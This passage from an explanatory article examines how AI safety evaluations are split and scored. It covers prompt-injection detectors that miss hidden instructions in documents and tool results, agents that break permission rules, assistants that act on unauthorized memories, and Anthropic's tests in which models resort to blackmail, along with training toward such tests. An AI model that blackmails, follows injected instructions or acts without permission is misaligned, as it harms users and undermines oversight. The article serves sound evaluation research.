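The number of units matters here too. Fomin gives a 95 percent interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC of 0.912, which treats the prompts as independent. That is reasonable for new prompts from the same 17 datasets, but a claim about a new dataset rests on only 17 units, and the detector's accuracy on them ranged from 43 to nearly 100 percent. If the 17 are treated as a random sample of possible datasets, the average accuracy is 81 percent, with an interval of about 72 to 89 percent. Even that average is a poor guide to any one new source. On a dataset of instructions hidden in the results of software tools, the detector caught 98.9 percent using Llama's activations and none using those of the smallest Qwen model.

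Holding out a dataset still leaves similar datasets in training, so Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points. For openly harmful requests, it fell from 71 to 45 percent, because the two datasets of this type are very similar and training on one had improved accuracy on the other. For the other categories, including harmless prompts, it fell by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Holding out a whole category does not always make the test harder, since accuracy on one dataset rose by 9.9 points when the rest of its category was also held out.

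Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, so the paper's favourable comparison of these detectors with other companies' products deserves some caution. The gap between the splits is more convincing, because it lowers the scores of Fomin's own detectors.

### A threshold chosen on one dataset

A detector in use also needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks an input. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a detector can have a good AUC on new data and still block the wrong inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this with three published detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. For each one, Biswas set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for the other datasets. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

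| Test set | ProtectAI | Meta, larger | Meta, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset used to set the threshold | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Standalone prompts from another dataset | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Documents with harmful content inserted | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Documents with an instruction that changes the task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The lowest miss rates are on new data, so changing the dataset can make a test easier. ProtectAI's detector also raised more false alarms on new data, flagging 40 percent of harmless documents and 46 percent of harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, compared with 1 percent of harmless prompts in the original dataset.

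Biswas's main finding is that the detectors assigned an average confidence of 0.99 to 1.00 that the attacks they missed were harmless, on every test set. This follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. Missed attacks score below the threshold, so the confidence could not have been lower than 0.972 on any test set. The similar results across test sets are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the data change.

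The calibration results are more informative. A detector is calibrated if about 20 percent of the inputs it scores at 0.2 are attacks, and likewise for other scores. The calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies. For the larger Meta detector on documents with harmful content, the error was 0.062, which looks good, but on the attacks alone it was 0.907. The test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every input at zero would have an error of 60/838, or 0.072. An average over mostly harmless inputs can hide almost complete failure on attacks, so it is safer to report the error separately for attacks and harmless inputs.

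### Agents that should withdraw an action

A test can also hold out whole types of scenario. *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) studies simulated agents that prepare actions such as purchase orders. When a supplier's certificate turns out to be wrong or somebody revokes a permission, the agent should suspend the actions that depended on that certificate or permission, leave the others alone, and resume the suspended ones only after a repair. A program computes the correct choice for every action at every step.

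Abouzahra generated the scenarios from 11 families, each with its own pattern of dependencies, and fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on 3,000 scenarios from five of them. There were two training sets. The enriched one added cases in which an action has an alternative source of support, and cases in which one permission is delegated from another. The agents then faced three tests:

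- **Fresh seeds:** 150 new scenarios from the five training families.
- **Held-out families:** 100 scenarios from three other families.
- **Held-out structures:** 100 scenarios from three more families, which recombine the patterns.

The table shows how often each model's choices agreed with the correct ones and, in brackets, the share of scenarios in which it proposed at least one action that broke the rules. (The model with original training had different fresh-seed scenarios from the other two.)

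| Model | Fresh seeds | Held-out families | Held-out structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45% (93%) | 54% (78%) | 54% (95%) |
| Original training | 82% (57%) | 79% (63%) | 77% (69%) |
| Enriched training | 84% (39%) | 92% (30%) | 83% (53%) |

The enriched model did better on held-out families than on new scenarios from its training families, but this doesn't show that it coped better with unfamiliar rules. The held-out test was probably easier, since the model also scored nine points higher on it before fine-tuning. Many of the rules behind the new scenario templates were also familiar, because the enriched training set contained the kinds of support and delegation that two of the three held-out families test.

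Scores for individual rules can show failures that overall agreement obscures. One held-out family tests whether an agent keeps an action that still has alternative support. The model with the original training wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 such actions, even though its overall agreement on that family was 84 percent. Three versions of the enriched model each withdrew at most one.

Neither training set covered prohibited combinations, in which two or more actions may not all go ahead in full and the agent has to scale back the last one. The enriched model in the table did this correctly in 0 of 19 cases in the held-out families and 0 of 21 in the held-out structures, but its overall agreement was 94 percent on each of the two families that contain these cases. A larger model without the fine-tuning got 14 of 19 and 15 of 21 right. Every prompt included the rule, so the fine-tuned model failed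 to apply an instruction it had been given. Evaluators should therefore score decisions that depend on a held-out rule separately from the rest.

The study produced 14,700 scored records from only 350 scenarios, because Abouzahra tested seven models with three prompts each and scored every reply under two settings. Abouzahra warns that the repeated prompts and replays are not independent cases. The enriched model's 53 percent rate of rule-breaking on held-out structures has a 95 percent interval of 43 to 63 percent, based on 100 scenarios. Treating that model's 600 records on these scenarios as independent would narrow the interval to about 49 to 57 percent without adding any evidence.

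Each version was also trained only once. The intervals account for the choice of test scenarios but not for variation between training runs, which was wide in Kim and Linzen's COGS experiments. Abouzahra also concedes that the training sets were developed alongside earlier evaluations, so there may have been no untouched final test.

### Customers and orders on both sides of a split

Scenarios that look separate can share people or records. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for assistants that condense conversations into stored memories. A memory can lose its source in the process. For example, "A third party says the user lives in Seattle" may become "The user lives in Seattle", and the assistant may later change the user's profile without permission.

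The benchmark starts from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms. The researchers made seven pairs of variants of each one. Within a pair, the same claim comes from the user in one variant and from a source that can't authorize the action in the other. This gives 350 pairs, or 700 conversations.

Zhan and colleagues found that the obvious split, with different tasks in training and testing, would leave six airline identifiers and 71 retail identifiers, such as customer, reservation and order numbers, on more than one side. The test could then include customers who also appeared in the data used to tune the system.

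They solved this by linking any two tasks that share an identifier and keeping all linked tasks in the same part of the split. If tasks A and B share a customer, and B and C share an order, all three stay together, even though A and C share no identifier. The final split has 30 conversations for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. No customer or order appears in more than one part, but all seven kinds of pair occur in every part, so the split can't show how a system would handle an eighth kind.

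In the final test, an assistant took a prohibited action in 10 of 70 cases without labels for the source of each memory, and in none with automatic labels. If the 70 cases were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate with labels would be 4.2 percent. But they come from ten conversations, and if the cases in each conversation succeed or fail together, the bound is again 26 percent. The ten failures without labels would be much stronger evidence that the problem is common if they were spread over all ten conversations than if they all came from two. Zhan and colleagues account for this grouping by resampling the 50 original conversations, instead of the pairs, for most of their intervals.

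### When a developer trains on the test

Outside readers usually can't tell which safety tests resemble a model's training data, but Anthropic has disclosed this for one set of its own tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. It reports that only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios built to resemble these tests.

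To study the effect, the researchers fine-tuned an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, in several ways. Before fine-tuning, it misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time on three such tests. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this rate only to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more data of this kind reduced it to about 1 percent.

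But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from its training scenarios. For Sonnet 4.5, the blackmail test was close to an instance-level split, so a low score on it is weak evidence about other situations.

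A much smaller dataset worked as well on the three tests and better on a broader assessment. In its examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Because these examples look quite unlike the tests, the improvement is better evidence of a general change. However, the researchers compared many variants of their datasets on the same three tests, which weakens the evidence somewhat. The three tests therefore served partly as a validation set, while the broader assessment is closer to a held-out set.

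Choosing between models by their test scores can mislead even if no test item enters training. Suppose every snapshot of a model fails in 10 percent of scenarios. Each snapshot then has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, chance of passing a test of ten scenarios. If a developer tests five snapshots and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 88 percent. Results from snapshots of the same training run are correlated, so the real effect is smaller. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes the stronger objection to a developer's alignment tests that if the developer also uses the results on many snapshots to steer training, the released model passes by construction.

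Using a large number of scenarios reduces sampling error but not the effect of training toward the test. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, or about two per scenario. That is a far better ratio than 100 paraphrases of each scenario, but it doesn't address training toward the test.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot in which outside organizations test a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. Google can't see the test prompts, and the evaluators can't see the model's weights. This keeps the individual prompts out of later training, but a developer could still train on scenarios of the same kind. Developers should therefore also state which kinds of scenario they trained on and which tests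 guided their choices.

### When a coarse split is the wrong choice

The most obvious drawback of holding out large units is that there are few of them. In Abouzahra's three held-out families, the enriched model proposed a rule-breaking action in 3, 30 and 58 percent of scenarios. The usual 95 percent interval for the average over families would run from 0 to 99 percent. With so few units, listing the result for each family is more useful than reporting an average and an interval.

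A coarse split also removes training data that the finished system will have. In Fomin's collection, a single dataset supplies 15,000 of the 26,052 prompts that test for instructions hidden in documents, emails or tool results. The detector got 63 percent of that dataset right when Fomin held it out, but some of its errors may come from losing more than half of the relevant examples. A detector trained on all the datasets could do better on a new source than these results suggest. Holding out a smaller dataset of the same type, or training on equal amounts of data in both conditions, would help separate the effect of losing training data from the effect of an unfamiliar source.

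The held-out shift may also never happen in deployment. Fomin accepts that leave-one-dataset-out results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets don't resemble real traffic, and that they understate the problem if the datasets were all made the same way. A company that filters one stable stream of messages would learn more from a random sample of its own recent messages, labelled by people, than from 17 public datasets. Neither kind of split can test how a detector handles attackers who change their behaviour in response to it.

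If evaluators don't know what will change, they can test at several levels with the same total number of prompts. For the customer-service assistant, 1,000 prompts could consist of 20 types of request with ten scenarios each and five paraphrases of each scenario. The evaluators could then report how much the failure rate varies between paraphrases, between scenarios and between types. If it hardly varies between types, the 200 scenarios are nearly independent, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the failure rate. If whole types succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent units, and the bound is 14 percent.
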